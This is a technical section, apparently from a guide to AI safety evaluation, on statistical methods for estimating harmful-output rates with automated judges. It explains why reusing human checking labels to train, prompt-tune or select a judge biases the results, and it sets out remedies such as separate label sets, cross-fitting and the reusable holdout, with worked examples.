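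Li, Zrnic and Candès (2025), in *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference*, found that active sampling could give less precise estimates than uniform sampling. They used survey data on a presidential candidate's approval and deliberately trained the model on too little data, which made its uncertainty scores poor. They then combined the two sampling methods, choosing the mix from estimates of the model's errors while allowing for those estimates to be wrong. On the survey, this gave better results than either method alone.

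Liu and colleagues adapted the method to the 19 question-answering systems. It beat a comparable version with uniform sampling for 18 of them, but beat their simple stratified average for only four. Martinon and colleagues suggest active sampling when the judge gives an uncertainty score for each output. Liu and colleagues' results suggest starting with stratified sampling instead, and using active sampling only if earlier human labels show that the judge tends to be more uncertain about the outputs it mislabels.

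Weighted selection can work at scale. Pinterest has run such a system daily for more than a year, though an AI model supplies the labels. An item's chance of selection rises with its number of views and with a risk score from another model. The score is never used as a label. A small constant keeps every item's chance above zero, and new items without a score get a typical one so they can still be selected. According to Dobi and colleagues, if the risk model gets worse, the confidence intervals tend to widen, but the weighting still prevents selection bias.

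All of these methods need every output to have a known, nonzero chance of being selected for labeling. The evaluator should record that chance when drawing the sample, because it can't be worked out from the labels later. Raters can also change it unnoticed by skipping outputs. If they skip a fifth of the harmful outputs but none of the harmless ones, the recorded chances will be too high for the harmful outputs, which matter most. Sending skipped outputs to another rater keeps the recorded chances accurate.

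## Why a judge must not learn from the labels that check it

A labelled sample represents the target population if its items were selected at random or with known probabilities. A test on that sample can still miss some of the judge's errors if the evaluator trained the judge on the same labels. Statisticians call this double-dipping. Evaluators are tempted to do it because human labels are expensive and are also the best material for improving a judge. If an evaluator with 1,000 human labels fine-tunes the judge on them (continues its training on the labelled outputs) and then counts the errors it still makes on those outputs, the count will usually be too low.

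### What has to be independent

The corrections described earlier need one condition: given the finished judge, the labelled outputs must still be a random sample from the target population.

To see what "given the finished judge" adds, imagine that the evaluator repeats the whole evaluation many times with new samples, then looks only at the repetitions that ended with one particular judge. If the developers finished the judge before anyone drew a sample, every repetition ends with that judge, so the evaluator looks at all of them. The samples vary as random samples do, and the judge in the worked example makes about 43 errors on each.

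Now suppose the evaluator trains the judge in each repetition until it reproduces every label. A particular judge can then result only from repetitions in which it makes no errors on the sample. A judge that mislabels 4.3% of outputs would have less than one chance in a billion billion of making no errors on 1,000 random ones. In the repetitions that produce this judge, the labelled outputs are therefore very different from a random sample, even though the evaluator drew them at random.

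The condition is that the human labels in this sample had no influence on how anyone built the judge. The judge's verdicts can still be related to those labels, since a useful judge agrees with people most of the time.

### Where the proof uses the condition

PPI is unbiased however poor the judge is, but the proof has a step that fails under label reuse. The step is easier to find if the formula starts with the human labels:

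PPI estimate = sample human rate + (pool flag rate − sample flag rate).

Training the judge doesn't affect the sample human rate, which still averages out to the true failure rate. But the two flag rates cancel only if the judge flags labelled outputs as often, on average, as new ones.

Zrnic and Candès (2023), in *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference*, justify this last step on the grounds that the model scoring a labelled output was not trained on it. The labelled output and a pool output are then both new to the judge, so it is equally likely to flag either. If the judge has trained on the labelled output, the step no longer follows, because training has pulled its verdict on that output towards the human label without doing the same for outputs in the pool.

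Other versions of the proof make the same assumption in different words. Lee and Kim (2026) prove in *MEC* that PPI is unbiased for any fixed predictor, meaning one not trained on the labelled data. They name reusing those labels to train the predictor as one of the method's two main caveats. Chen, Lu and colleagues assume in their proof that the judge has the same sensitivity and specificity in the labelled sample as in the pool.

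Training can remove an error from the labelled sample in two ways. Suppose the judge wrongly flags a homework answer about chlorine. If training teaches it that school chemistry is harmless, the judge improves, and similar false flags disappear from the pool too. If training only teaches it to pass that particular answer, similar false flags remain in the pool. Fine-tuning usually does some of both, so the judge makes fewer errors on the outputs it was trained on than on new ones.

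The resulting bias has a simple form. If the judge's average error is its flag rate minus the human rate, as before, then

average PPI estimate = true failure rate + (average error on new outputs − average error on labelled outputs).

The confidence interval depends on the same condition. Most of the PPI standard error usually comes from how much the judge's errors vary within the labelled sample. When training on those labels removes errors there, the standard error shrinks, although the judge may be no more reliable on the pool. Reusing labels can therefore bias the estimate while making it look more precise.

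### A judge that has memorised the labels

In the extreme case, the evaluator fine-tunes the worked example's judge until it reproduces all 1,000 human labels, but the judge gets no better on new outputs. It still flags 830 of the 10,000 outputs in the pool.

On the labelled sample, the judge now flags exactly the 50 outputs that people called harmful. Its average error there is zero, so PPI subtracts nothing from the pool's flag rate, and the "corrected" failure rate is still the raw 8.3%. The judge's errors on the sample also have no variance, so the only uncertainty in the formula comes from the size of the pool. The 95% interval is the same as for the uncorrected rate, 7.8% to 8.8%, and excludes the true rate of 5%.

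The Rogan–Gladen estimator fails in the same way. The judge appears to have 100% sensitivity and specificity, so the formula subtracts no false flags and divides by 1. The result is again 8.3%, with the same interval.

Partial memorisation is more likely in practice. Suppose training removes 19 of the 38 false flags and two of the five misses from the labelled sample, again with no improvement on new outputs. The judge now flags 66 outputs in the sample, 16 more than people called harmful. PPI therefore subtracts 1.6 points instead of the correct 3.3 and estimates a failure rate of 6.7%.

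The table compares the three cases. The judge performs equally well on new outputs in all of them.

| | No label reuse | Half the sample errors gone | All the sample errors gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors on the labelled sample | 43 | 22 | 0 |
| Measured accuracy | 95.7% | 97.8% | 100% |
| PPI | 5.0% (3.6% to 6.4%) | 6.7% (5.6% to 7.8%) | 8.3% (7.8% to 8.8%) |
| PPI++ | 5.0% (4.0% to 6.0%) | 6.1% (5.2% to 7.0%) | 8.0% (7.5% to 8.5%) |
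| Rogan–Gladen | 5.0% (3.4% to 6.6%) | 6.8% (5.7% to 8.0%) | 8.3% (7.8% to 8.8%) |

Every interval in the last two columns excludes the true rate. PPI++ does slightly better because it gives the judge less than full weight. But the evaluator sets that weight from the same labels, so the weight rises from 0.49 to 0.91 as the judge appears to become perfect.

The human labels alone still give a valid estimate, because training a judge on them doesn't change them. An evaluator who has reused the labels and can't collect more should report only that estimate.

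Comparing the judge's flag rates on the sample and the pool can sometimes reveal the problem. A judge that has memorised everything flags 5.0% of the sample and 8.3% of the pool, a gap far too large to be chance. In the milder case the rates are 6.6% and 8.3%, and chance would produce a gap that large in about one sample in 25. If training had removed as many misses as false flags, there would be no gap. The estimate could then be about right, but its interval would still be too narrow.

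### Label reuse in a housing study

Song and colleagues measured the effect of reuse with the housing data they also used to study biased selection. They trained XGBoost, a method that combines many small decision trees, to predict house prices, then used PPI and PPI++ to estimate an intercept and the coefficients for income, night-time lights and road length.

In each run, they had an external set of labelled observations for training and 1,000 internal labels for the correction. They trained the model either on the external labels alone ("holdout") or on the external and internal labels together ("double-dipping"). They repeated this 200 times for each size of external set and counted how often the 90% intervals contained the true values. The table gives the results for PPI++, as ranges across the four numbers.

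| External labels | Internal labels as a share of training data under reuse | Coverage with reuse | Coverage with holdout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 50% | 47% to 88% | 88% to 95% |
| 4,600 | 18% | 70% to 93% | 90% to 92% |
| 23,000 | 4% | 92% to 93% | 92% to 95% |

With 1,000 external labels, reuse cut coverage to between 47% and 54% for three of the four numbers. Coverage for the road length coefficient was still 88%, even though reuse narrowed its interval just as much. An evaluator who checked only that coefficient would have seen little wrong.

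The intervals under reuse were about a third as wide as those from the 1,000 internal labels alone. Taken at face value, this means each label used with the model gave as much precision as nine or ten labels alone, a much larger saving factor than any in the earlier comparisons of judges. With holdout training, the saving factor was between 1.0 and 1.2, so almost all of the apparent gain came from reuse.

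With 23,000 external labels, the damage to coverage almost disappeared. One reason is that the internal labels made up only 4% of the training data, so the model had less chance to fit their peculiarities. Another probable reason is that the external observations came from the same housing data. A model trained on so many of them makes predictions that need little correction, so a faulty correction does less harm.

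Safety evaluators can't count on that second protection. A judge's original training data may be very large but come from older systems or a different rubric, and its errors on the new system may then need a large correction. If the evaluator fine-tunes this judge on the 1,000 checking labels in a separate last step, those labels are all of the data in that step, so the 4% figure would understate their influence.

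### Simple and flexible models

Reusing labels doesn't always cause harm. PPI++ sets its weight from the same labels that it uses for the correction, and this works well in large samples. Whether reuse causes harm depends on how closely a model can fit the labels, which Ji and colleagues examine in an appendix to the June 2026 version of their paper on recalibration.

They prove that reuse adds a term to the estimate's error. This term reflects how much further the learned model's average on the labelled sample departs from its population average than a fixed model's would. If the learned model has a small, fixed number of adjustable parameters, the term becomes negligible as the number of labels grows. If the model is flexible, the term may persist and add both bias and variance.

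The term can persist even if the model becomes nearly perfect on new data. Ji and colleagues construct a model that stores the label of every training item and predicts every new item with the same error, 1/√*n*, where *n* is the number of labels. The error shrinks as *n* grows, but the confidence interval shrinks at the same rate, so the bias never becomes small relative to the interval.

In a simulation, Ji and colleagues learned the relation between scores and labels, then used it to estimate the average label. They compared models of increasing flexibility. Each run had 500 labelled and 5,000 unlabelled items, all with scores. The true labels were a wave-shaped function of the score plus random noise.

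One learner was a polynomial of degree five, which has only six coefficients to adjust. The others were decision trees, which split the items into smaller and smaller groups and predict the average label in each. A tree with no depth limit can put every labelled item in its own group and so reproduce all the labels, including their noise.

The table shows results over 200 runs. The actual error is how much the estimates varied between runs, and the reported error is the standard error an evaluator would have calculated. Both are for the version that reused the labels. The last column is for cross-fitting, in which each item's score comes from a model that never trained on that item's label.

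| Learner | Actual error | Reported error | Coverage of 95% intervals with reuse | Coverage with cross-fitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polynomial | 0.045 | 0.049 | 95.5% | 95.5% |
| Tree, depth 5 | 0.047 | 0.042 | 93% | 95% |
| Tree, depth 10 | 0.051 | 0.032 | 79% | 95% |
| Tree, no depth limit | 0.055 | 0.017 | 44.5% | 94% |

Reusing the labels made no difference for the polynomial, because six coefficients fitted to 500 labels can absorb only about 1% of the noise. The unlimited tree absorbed all of it.

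Ranking the learners by reported error reversed their true order, so the unlimited tree appeared to be the most precise when it was the least. In this simulation, the tree's actual error was about 0.055, more than three times its reported error. The 500 labels alone would have had the same standard error, so the tree added no precision. An evaluator who compared several fine-tuned judges on reused labels and kept the one with the narrowest interval could easily pick the one that had memorised the most.

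Bias played almost no part in these failures. If the trees' estimates were centred on the truth, intervals of the reported widths would contain it about 92%, 78% and 45% of the time, very close to what Ji and colleagues observed. The memorising judge in the worked example fails differently. Its false flags greatly outnumber its misses, so training hides a large average error. This imbalance is common when harm is rare, so safety evaluations risk a biased estimate as well as an interval that is too narrow.

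### What this suggests for language-model judges

No published experiment seems to have fine-tuned a language-model judge and compared the corrected failure rates from reused labels with those from separate labels. Some studies come close. Krsteski, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data*, fine-tuned language models to imitate survey respondents. They state in a footnote that reusing the fine-tuning data would violate PPI's guarantees, but they did not measure the effect. *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research* (2026) applies a correction similar to PPI to labels from a fine-tuned RoBERTa, a small language model often used for classification. It uses cross-fitting to avoid reuse, so it doesn't measure the effect either.

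The nearest evidence comes from other kinds of model. Lee and Kim ran 2,000 simulations with four learners, including a neural network. The simulations used 100 to 500 labelled items and 1,000 unlabelled ones, and half of the ten input variables were irrelevant to the outcome. When Lee and Kim used the same labels to train a model and to correct its predictions, the 95% intervals often contained the true average less than 95% of the time, especially with few labels.

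Unlike most of these learners, language models have already trained on huge amounts of other text. This might protect them, since a model that starts with a good grasp of the task has less need to memorise. *Does Predictive Performance Translate to Causal Performance?* (2026) partly tests this idea with TabPFN, a model pre-trained to make predictions from tables of data. The study used TabPFN to estimate treatment effects, which requires predicting who received the treatment.

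With 200 observations, pre-training did not protect TabPFN from the effects of making predictions for the same observations it had learned from. The reported standard errors were less than half the correct size. Its predictions of who received the treatment scored 0.95 to 0.97 on those observations but only 0.70 to 0.72 on others, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Cross-fitting raised the coverage of the intervals by 27.5 percentage points in a simple setting and 41.5 in a complex one. With 1,200 observations the problem had nearly disappeared, and in the simple setting the reported standard errors without cross-fitting were 95% of the correct size.

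These models suggest that reusing training labels to check a fine-tuned language-model judge is probably unsafe. Fine-tuning can adjust millions or billions of parameters, and after several passes over 1,000 labelled outputs a judge may reproduce most of the labels. This makes it more like a deep decision tree than a polynomial. Rare harm adds to the risk because the judge in the worked example has only 50 harmful outputs to learn from, which it could easily memorise.

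The amount of damage is much less certain. A brief fine-tuning run that changes few parameters might cause little, and TabPFN's results suggest that more labels help. Adjusting only one or two numbers, such as a constant added to every score, is close to the polynomial case. To measure how much a particular judge has memorised, an evaluator would have to compare the judge's errors on the training outputs with its errors on separately labelled ones. But an evaluator who has those separate labels can avoid the problem by using them for the correction.

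### Fine-tuning on separate labels is legitimate

An evaluator can still fine-tune a judge on human labels. The proof allows any method of building the judge, provided that the labels used to check it come from outputs that weren't used to build it. Both sets of labels can come from the same raters, using the same rubric on the same system. Song and colleagues note that even outputs from a model's original test set can serve for the correction, if the developers never used them to train, tune or choose the model.

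Suppose that, in the worked example, the evaluator fine-tunes the judge on one set of labels and this really does halve its errors on new outputs. On a separate labelled sample of 1,000, the judge makes 19 false flags and three misses, the same counts as in the milder case of memorisation. But here the improvement extends to the pool, so the judge flags about 660 outputs there instead of 830. PPI subtracts 1.6 points from 6.6% and gives the correct rate, 5.0%.

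Separate labels have a cost, since every label spent on training is one fewer for the correction. Ye, Zhao and Wang (2025), in *Fine-Tune, Then Rectify*, work out when the cost is worth paying. They divide the human labels into two sets with no overlap, fine-tune on one and apply plain PPI with the other. With a very large pool, this beats an average of all the human labels only if

1 − (variance of the judge's errors / variance of human labels) > share of labels spent on fine-tuning.

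The variance here is that of the fine-tuned judge's errors on new outputs. In the worked example, the left side is 0.12 before fine-tuning, so an evaluator who spends 200 of the 1,000 labels on training must raise it above 0.20. If training halved the judge's errors, the left side would rise to 0.54, and PPI++ with the remaining 800 labels would have a standard error of about 0.48 points, compared with 0.53 for the original judge and all 1,000 labels. Halving the errors is optimistic, however, because 200 random outputs would include only about ten harmful ones.

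The gains can be larger when each label provides more information. Ye and colleagues used the text of wine reviews to estimate the average score critics gave. With 10,000 labelled reviews, the intervals were narrowest when about 10% of the labels were used for training, and any share from 5% to 20% did nearly as well. Across the sample sizes they tested, their method matched the precision of a plain average of human scores with 48% to 54% fewer labels.

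Krsteski and colleagues also found that most of the labels should be used for correction. They split 1,000 human answers about diet between fine-tuning and correction, and the estimates were closest to the truth when 20% were used for fine-tuning.

Fine-tuned models still needed a correction. In their main comparison, Krsteski and colleagues fine-tuned models on answers from earlier rounds of two surveys, then used them to estimate the average answers to three questions in the latest rounds. Without a correction, the estimates were off by 35% on average. Correcting them with PPI++ and 100 human answers to each question reduced the average error to 3%. Nearly all of that accuracy came from the human answers, because adding the fine-tuned models helped only about as much as collecting two more answers per hundred.

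## Keeping training, tuning and checking labels apart

Human labels influence a judge most obviously through fine-tuning, but they also influence it when evaluators use them to word a prompt, set a cut-off or choose which judge to keep. The harm depends on how many such decisions evaluators make and how closely each one can fit the labelled sample.

### Rewriting the prompt and adding examples

To improve a judge's prompt, an evaluator usually runs a draft on the labelled sample, reads the outputs where the judge and the raters disagree, and adds instructions to deal with them. As with fine-tuning, some of these instructions improve the judge in general, while others fix only one output in the sample. After several rounds, the prompt can contain many of these single-output fixes, and the judge then agrees with the raters more often on the sample than it will on new outputs.

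Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input*. They needed a judge to score from 1 to 5 how faithfully a sentence reported a set of facts. They labelled 540 sentences themselves and repeatedly rewrote the prompt to bring one model, DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview, closer to their labels. Then they tested the final prompt on 108 other labelled sentences. DeepSeek's weighted kappa, a version of kappa that counts large disagreements more heavily, fell from 0.555 to 0.350. They also ran the prompt on three other models, one of them at two reasoning settings, and those kappas changed by 0.05 or less.

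Kochelka and colleagues attribute the drop to overfitting. Chance may explain part of it, since the fall in exact agreement from 54.8% to 48.1% is within normal variation for 108 sentences. But the fact that only DeepSeek got worse is consistent with overfitting, because the prompt was written in response to DeepSeek's mistakes. The choice of judge also affected the answer to the study's main question, whether models report false facts less faithfully than true ones. The difference was 0.177 points with DeepSeek as the judge and 0.049 with Kimi K3, the judge they finally chose.

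Labels can also enter the prompt as worked examples. *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026) used software that inserts labelled cases into a judge's prompt. Of 30 labelled cases, 20 were available as examples and ten were kept for checking the judge. Agreement on those ten rose from 0.80 to 0.86, where 1 is perfect. If the check had used all 30 cases and the judge had copied the scores of the 20 examples, agreement would have appeared to be 0.95. Keeping the cases apart avoided this inflation, but ten cases are too few to show whether a rise of 0.06 is real.

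### Choosing a cut-off

If a judge returns scores, the evaluator has to choose a cut-off for flagging outputs. Suppose the evaluator sets it so that the judge flags 45 of the 50 harmful outputs in the worked example. The measured sensitivity is then 90% because the evaluator chose it, so it is no longer a test of the judge. On new harmful outputs, sensitivity would average 45/51, or 88%. In general, a cut-off that catches the *k* highest-scoring of *n* harmful outputs catches a fraction *k*/(*n* + 1) of new ones on average.

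The gap grows quickly as the sample shrinks. A cut-off that catches nine of the ten harmful outputs in a sample will catch only 82% of new ones, so an evaluator who sets a separate cut-off for each category of harm can end up with very optimistic figures. A single cut-off chosen on 1,000 random labels has little effect on the PPI estimate of the failure rate, because one adjustable number can't fit much of the noise in 1,000 labels.

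### Picking the best of twenty judges

Suppose an evaluator writes twenty prompts, and each produces a judge that mislabels 4.3% of outputs, like the one in the worked example. The evaluator tests all twenty judges on the same 200 labelled outputs and keeps the judge with the fewest errors.

Each judge makes 8.6 errors on average, but the number varies by chance. If the judges' errors are independent, the one with the fewest makes only 3.7 on average. An evaluator who selects that judge will measure its accuracy as about 98.1%, although its true accuracy is 95.7%, the same as that of the other nineteen.

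This luck also inflates the estimated failure rate. Most of the missing errors are false flags, so the judge's average error on the sample is about 1.4 percentage points instead of 3.3. PPI therefore subtracts too little from the pool's 8.3% flag rate, and its estimate averages 6.9% when the true rate is 5%.

Real candidates make many of the same errors, so luck inflates the winner's score less. If the correlation between any two judges' errors were 0.5, the winner's measured accuracy would be about 1.7 points too high instead of 2.4. More labels also reduce the inflation. With 1,000 labels and independent errors, the winner would appear to mislabel 3.1% of outputs.

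An evaluator who wrote all twenty prompts before seeing any labels can also correct for choosing among them by using wider intervals. With twenty comparisons, the interval extends 3.02 standard errors either side of the estimate instead of 1.96, which makes it 54% wider. Getting back to the original width would take about 2.4 times as many labels. The method fails if the evaluator wrote some prompts in response to how earlier ones performed, because the number of possible prompts is then unknown.

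### Using the same sample for every release

A team that tests each new version of its judge on the same labelled sample makes the same kind of choice, only more slowly. If it keeps only the changes that lower the error count, then after twenty versions it has picked the best of twenty. The result can be even worse if the team reads the individual errors, because it could add a rule for each of the 43 mistakes in the worked example and reach a perfect score with little improvement on new outputs. Teams can easily overlook this because no single release involves training on the checking labels.

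### Public datasets the judge may have seen

A judge may also have been trained on labels years before an evaluation begins. The company Unitary, for example, trained three models for its toxicity classifier Detoxify on public comments from competitions organised by Jigsaw, a Google unit that works on online harms. The documentation page for one of the models, *unbiased toxic roberta*, lists the training data for all three. According to Unitary's *How well can we detoxify comments online?*, the third competition combined the data from the other two.

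| Detoxify model | Training data | Jigsaw comments it has not learned from |
|---|---|---|
| original | Wikipedia comments (2018) | Civil Comments |
| unbiased | Civil Comments (2019) | Wikipedia comments |
| multilingual | Both (2020) | Neither set |

If an evaluator runs Unitary's "unbiased" model on 10,000 new comments and corrects its flag rate with 1,000 labelled comments from the model's training data, the evaluator is reusing labels, even though Unitary did the training. The evaluator could instead use comments from a competition's test set, but only if Unitary did not use them to choose between models.

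Detoxify's "original" model was not trained on Civil Comments labels, so checking it against them would not reuse training labels. But they would still be wrong for a chatbot evaluation, because comments on news sites are not a random sample of the chatbot's outputs. With either model, the evaluator can instead label a random sample of the chatbot's own outputs, which Detoxify was not trained on.

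The problem is less obvious when researchers test a correction method on a public dataset. They often treat a random part as labelled and hide the labels of the rest. If the judge was trained on all the comments, its accuracy is inflated equally on both parts, so PPI still gives an unbiased estimate for the dataset as a whole. But the judge would be less accurate on new comments, so the experiment exaggerates how many human labels the method can save.

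Shared training data can also make a judge resemble its reference. Chen and colleagues used Detoxify in place of human raters in their toxicity experiment. Their judge was a copy of Detoxify retrained on only the most and least toxic comments in a Jigsaw dataset. This let them control how far the judge diverged from the reference, which they wanted to study. But agreement between two such closely related models is weak evidence of how well either would agree with people.

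The training data of large language models is much harder to trace. A published safety benchmark may include prompts, model responses and human labels, any of which may have ended up in a judge's training data. Leaked labels are the most serious problem, because a judge that has memorised them can repeat them. Prompts and responses without labels can still cause problems if the judge treats familiar text differently from the new outputs in the pool.

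### Near-duplicates and several responses to one prompt

Splitting labelled outputs at random can put responses to the same prompt in both the training and checking sets. Suppose an evaluator has 1,000 labelled outputs, five for each of 200 prompts, and randomly chooses 800 for training and 200 for checking. About 99.8% of the checking outputs will then have at least one response to the same prompt in the training set. A judge can do well on the checking set by learning which prompts tend to produce harmful outputs, but that won't help it with new prompts.

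The evaluator should therefore split by prompt, keeping all responses to a prompt in the same set. Slightly reworded prompts should also stay together, as should the many versions of a request that an automated jailbreak search produces. Grouping near-duplicates is safer than deleting them, because deletion changes the population if real users also repeat themselves. Splitting by response is acceptable only if the pool consists of further responses to the same prompts and the evaluator is not interested in other prompts.

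Labels on repeated prompts also carry less information than the same number of labels on different prompts. If the correlation in harmfulness between two responses to the same prompt is 0.5, using five responses per prompt triples the variance. The 1,000 labels are then equivalent to about 333 independent ones, and the standard error from human labels alone rises from 0.69 points to 1.19. Kochelka and colleagues accounted for this by calculating their intervals from resampled groups of sentences, keeping sentences generated from the same facts together.

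### Three separate sets of labels

The most direct solution is to use each label for only one purpose. Cheung, Veeraraghavan and colleagues (2026) do this in *Conformal Certification of Reasoning Trace Prefixes*, for a method that decides how much of a model's step-by-step reasoning to keep before the first likely error. They use one set of labels to train the score that rates each step, another to choose the cut-off, and a third to test the result. They fix the score before choosing the cut-off. They also keep all the steps from one piece of reasoning in the same set, so their guarantee holds even if those steps are closely related.

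Keeping the labels apart leaves fewer for the correction. The evaluator in the worked example could use 200 labels for training, 200 for tuning and 600 for checking. The standard error of PPI++ would then rise from 0.53 points to 0.67 if the judge did not improve, or to 0.55 if training and tuning halved the judge's errors.

The evaluator can recover some of this loss, because the plain average of the 400 labels used to build the judge is still a valid estimate of the failure rate. A weighted average of that estimate and the PPI++ estimate from the other 600 labels would have a standard error of 0.57 points if the judge had not improved and 0.49 if its errors had halved.

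### Fresh labels after freezing the judge

An evaluator who has already used every label for tuning can freeze the judge and collect new labels to check it. The new labels can't have influenced the judge because they didn't exist when it was finished. However, they cost as much as the old ones, and if the evaluator changes the judge in response to them, they can no longer serve as an independent check.

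Freezing has to cover the exact model version, the prompt, the examples, the cut-off and any code that turns the judge's answer into a label. A model's name is not always enough to identify it. Unitary warns that the copies of its models on the hosting site Hugging Face give different results from those in its Detoxify library.

### Cross-fitting with five folds

Cross-fitting lets every label help both to build a judge and to check one, but never the same judge. Zrnic and Candès call their version cross-prediction. With 1,000 labels and a pool of 10,000 outputs, it works as follows:

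1. Group the labelled outputs by prompt and assign the groups at random to five folds of about 200 outputs each.
2. Set the first fold aside and use the other 800 labels to build a judge, including every choice of prompt, examples and cut-off.
3. Freeze this judge, then run it on the 200 outputs in the first fold and on the whole pool.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for each of the other folds, starting again from the original model.
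5. Average the five judges' flag rates on the pool, weighting by fold size if the folds are unequal.
6. For each labelled output, take the verdict of the judge that never saw its label and subtract the human label. Average these differences over all 1,000 outputs and subtract the result from the pool's flag rate.

Suppose the five judges flag 640, 690, 655, 670 and 645 outputs in the pool, an average of 6.6%. On the folds they were not trained on, they make 19 false flags and three misses in total, so they overstate the failure rate by an average of 1.6 points. Subtracting this from 6.6% gives a corrected failure rate of 5.0%.

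These are the same error rates as in the earlier example where fine-tuning halved the judge's errors. With PPI++ weighting, the standard error would be about 0.44 points, compared with 0.48 when the evaluator used 200 labels for training and 800 for the correction. Each judge also trains on 800 labels instead of 200, so the assumption that fine-tuning halves the errors is more realistic here.

The main drawback is the extra computing, since the evaluator builds five judges and collects 50,000 verdicts on the pool instead of 10,000. To calculate the intervals, Zrnic and Candès also retrained their models on 30 random subsets of the labels, which would take a lot of computing for a large language model. Their proof assumes that training is stable, meaning that the verdicts of judges built from different samples converge as the samples grow. This is hard to verify, but large disagreements among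 the five judges on the pool would suggest that training is unstable.

One shortcut is to build a sixth judge from all 1,000 labels and run only that one on the pool. Lee and Kim (2026), in *Statistical Optimality of Prediction-Powered Inference*, allow this, and it works in large samples if the judges become accurate enough. In smaller samples, the correction would be based on the errors of the first five judges but applied to the sixth. If the sixth judge flagged 6.2% of the pool instead of 6.6%, the switch alone would lower the estimate by 0.4 percentage points.

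#### Why every choice belongs inside the folds

Cross-fitting protects only against choices made separately for each fold, without that fold's labels. Suppose the evaluator uses all 1,000 labels to pick the best-scoring of twenty equally good prompts, then divides the labels into folds. Because the labels in every fold were already used to choose the prompt, the chosen judge would still appear to mislabel 3.1% of outputs instead of 4.3%, as it would without folds.

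If the evaluator instead picks a prompt separately for each fold, using only the other 800 labels, luck on those 800 doesn't affect the judge's results on the 200 outputs used to check it. The judge's measured error rate on those 200 averages 4.3%, which is correct. The five folds may well end up with different prompts, which is fine because the method averages the judges. Song and colleagues apply the same rule to preparing the data, selecting variables and choosing training settings.

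Cross-fitting is difficult when a person writes the prompts, because someone who has read the judge's mistakes in the first four folds can't forget them before writing a prompt that those folds will check. It therefore suits automatic procedures, such as fine-tuning or software that searches for good prompts. Editing prompts by hand would require a different person for each fold, so setting aside a separate checking sample is usually easier.

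### Cross-fitting compared with a simple split

Zrnic and Candès compared cross-prediction with using human labels alone and with a simple split, in which some labels train the model and the rest correct it. In one experiment, they estimated how much of the Amazon rainforest had disappeared, using satellite images and 319 to 957 labelled locations. In another, which is closer to fine-tuning a judge, they estimated the share of spiral galaxies among 167,434 telescope images, using 10,000 to 30,000 labels and a pre-trained image model that they fine-tuned for the task.

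Cross-prediction gave narrower intervals than the simple split in every experiment, and both had satisfactory coverage. With the smallest number of labels in the rainforest and galaxy experiments, the ends of its intervals also varied about 19% to 24% less between runs than those of either alternative. A simple split adds variation because its result depends on which labels go into training.

They also tried training a single model on all the rainforest labels and correcting it with the same labels. This gave narrower intervals than cross-prediction, but the intervals contained the true value less often than they should have. The loss of coverage was moderate and shrank with more labels.

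#### When human labels alone do better

Cross-fitting makes the estimate valid but not necessarily more precise. In one of Zrnic and Candès's artificial datasets, the inputs contained no information about the outcome, and the endpoints of the cross-prediction intervals varied about 27% to 29% more than those of intervals based on human labels alone.

Later work found the same problem when the inputs were informative. Song and colleagues applied five-fold cross-fitting to 1,000 labelled observations from their housing data. The resulting intervals were about as wide as those from the labels alone, and sometimes wider. They became much narrower only when the model also received an artificial variable that closely tracked house prices.

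In *Statistical Optimality of Prediction-Powered Inference*, Lee and Kim simulated 10,000 samples at each of several sizes. The table shows the average width of the 95% intervals, with coverage in brackets, for a population of 500 and an irregular relationship that was hard to learn.

| Human labels | Labels alone | Five-fold cross-fitting | Label reuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.88 (94.2%) | 1.77 (91.3%) | 0.53 (41.8%) |
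| 100 | 0.62 (94.5%) | 0.85 (93.4%) | 0.42 (70.0%) |
| 250 | 0.40 (94.9%) | 0.42 (95.9%) | 0.33 (91.7%) |

With 50 labels, cross-fitting doubled the width of the interval compared with using the labels alone, and with 250 it still offered no gain. These results contradict Lee and Kim's claim that cross-fitting consistently outperformed labels alone. Cross-fitting did help with an easier relationship, and with this one when there were more data. With 400 labels in a population of 2,000, its intervals were 15% narrower than those from the labels alone.

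The results are poor partly because the standard method gives the model's predictions full weight, as plain PPI does, so a weak model adds noise. Tuning the weight as PPI++ does, using predictions on the held-out folds, should limit this noise. Lee and Kim's method in *MEC* does nearly the same thing in large samples. In simulations with 100 labels and 1,000 unlabelled items, ordinary cross-fitting gave wider intervals than labels alone for two of four types of model. Lee and Kim's method gave narrower intervals than ordinary cross-fitting and kept coverage close to 95%.

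Lee and Kim also avoid folds by training one model on all the labels, then widening the interval to account for the reuse. Coverage was about as good as with cross-fitting, but the correction requires a formula for how strongly each prediction depends on each training label. They derive one for kernel ridge regression, a method for fitting smooth curves, but no such formula is available for a fine-tuned language model.

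### The reusable holdout

*The Reusable Holdout* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) proposes a way to test a new version every month on one set of labels indefinitely, which none of these repairs allows. Developers can study the training labels freely but cannot directly access a separate set, the holdout. They send each question about the holdout, such as how often a new judge errs, to a program that has both sets.

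The program calculates the answer on each set. If the two answers are close, it returns the one from the training set, which reveals almost nothing about the holdout. If they differ by more than a threshold, the judge has probably overfitted, and the program returns the holdout answer with random noise added. It also adds noise to the threshold, so developers can't work out the holdout labels from a long series of questions. Each answer that reveals a large gap uses up part of a fixed budget, and when the budget runs out, the team needs new labels.

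Dwork and colleagues demonstrated the reusable holdout on artificial data with random labels, so no classifier could be more than 50% accurate on new data. After they used an ordinary holdout to choose variables, the classifier's measured accuracy on that holdout was over 60%. The reusable holdout gave the correct figure of about 50%.

For a safety evaluator, the main limitation is the number of labels. With 1,000 outputs in each set, the judge's measured error rates in the worked example would typically differ by about 0.9 points by chance, so the threshold would have to be two or three points to avoid constant false alarms. But a judge that had memorised half of its errors would show a gap of only 2.1 points, so the program might well return the misleadingly low error rate from the training set. The method also fails if a developer reads the holdout outputs to see what went wrong, which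 is often the most helpful way to improve a judge.

The reusable holdout can help a team decide which version of a judge to develop further. A fresh sample is safer for a published failure rate, because the usual confidence intervals don't account for the noise the reusable holdout adds or for the answers it returns from the training set.

### When nobody knows what the judge has seen

Song and colleagues point out that no statistical test can verify that a judge is independent of the labels, so evaluators have to document where the judge came from. For each labelled set, a useful record would include when people labelled it, who has had access to it, whether it has been published, and every decision about the judge that relied on it. The evaluator should also record the judge's exact version and release date.

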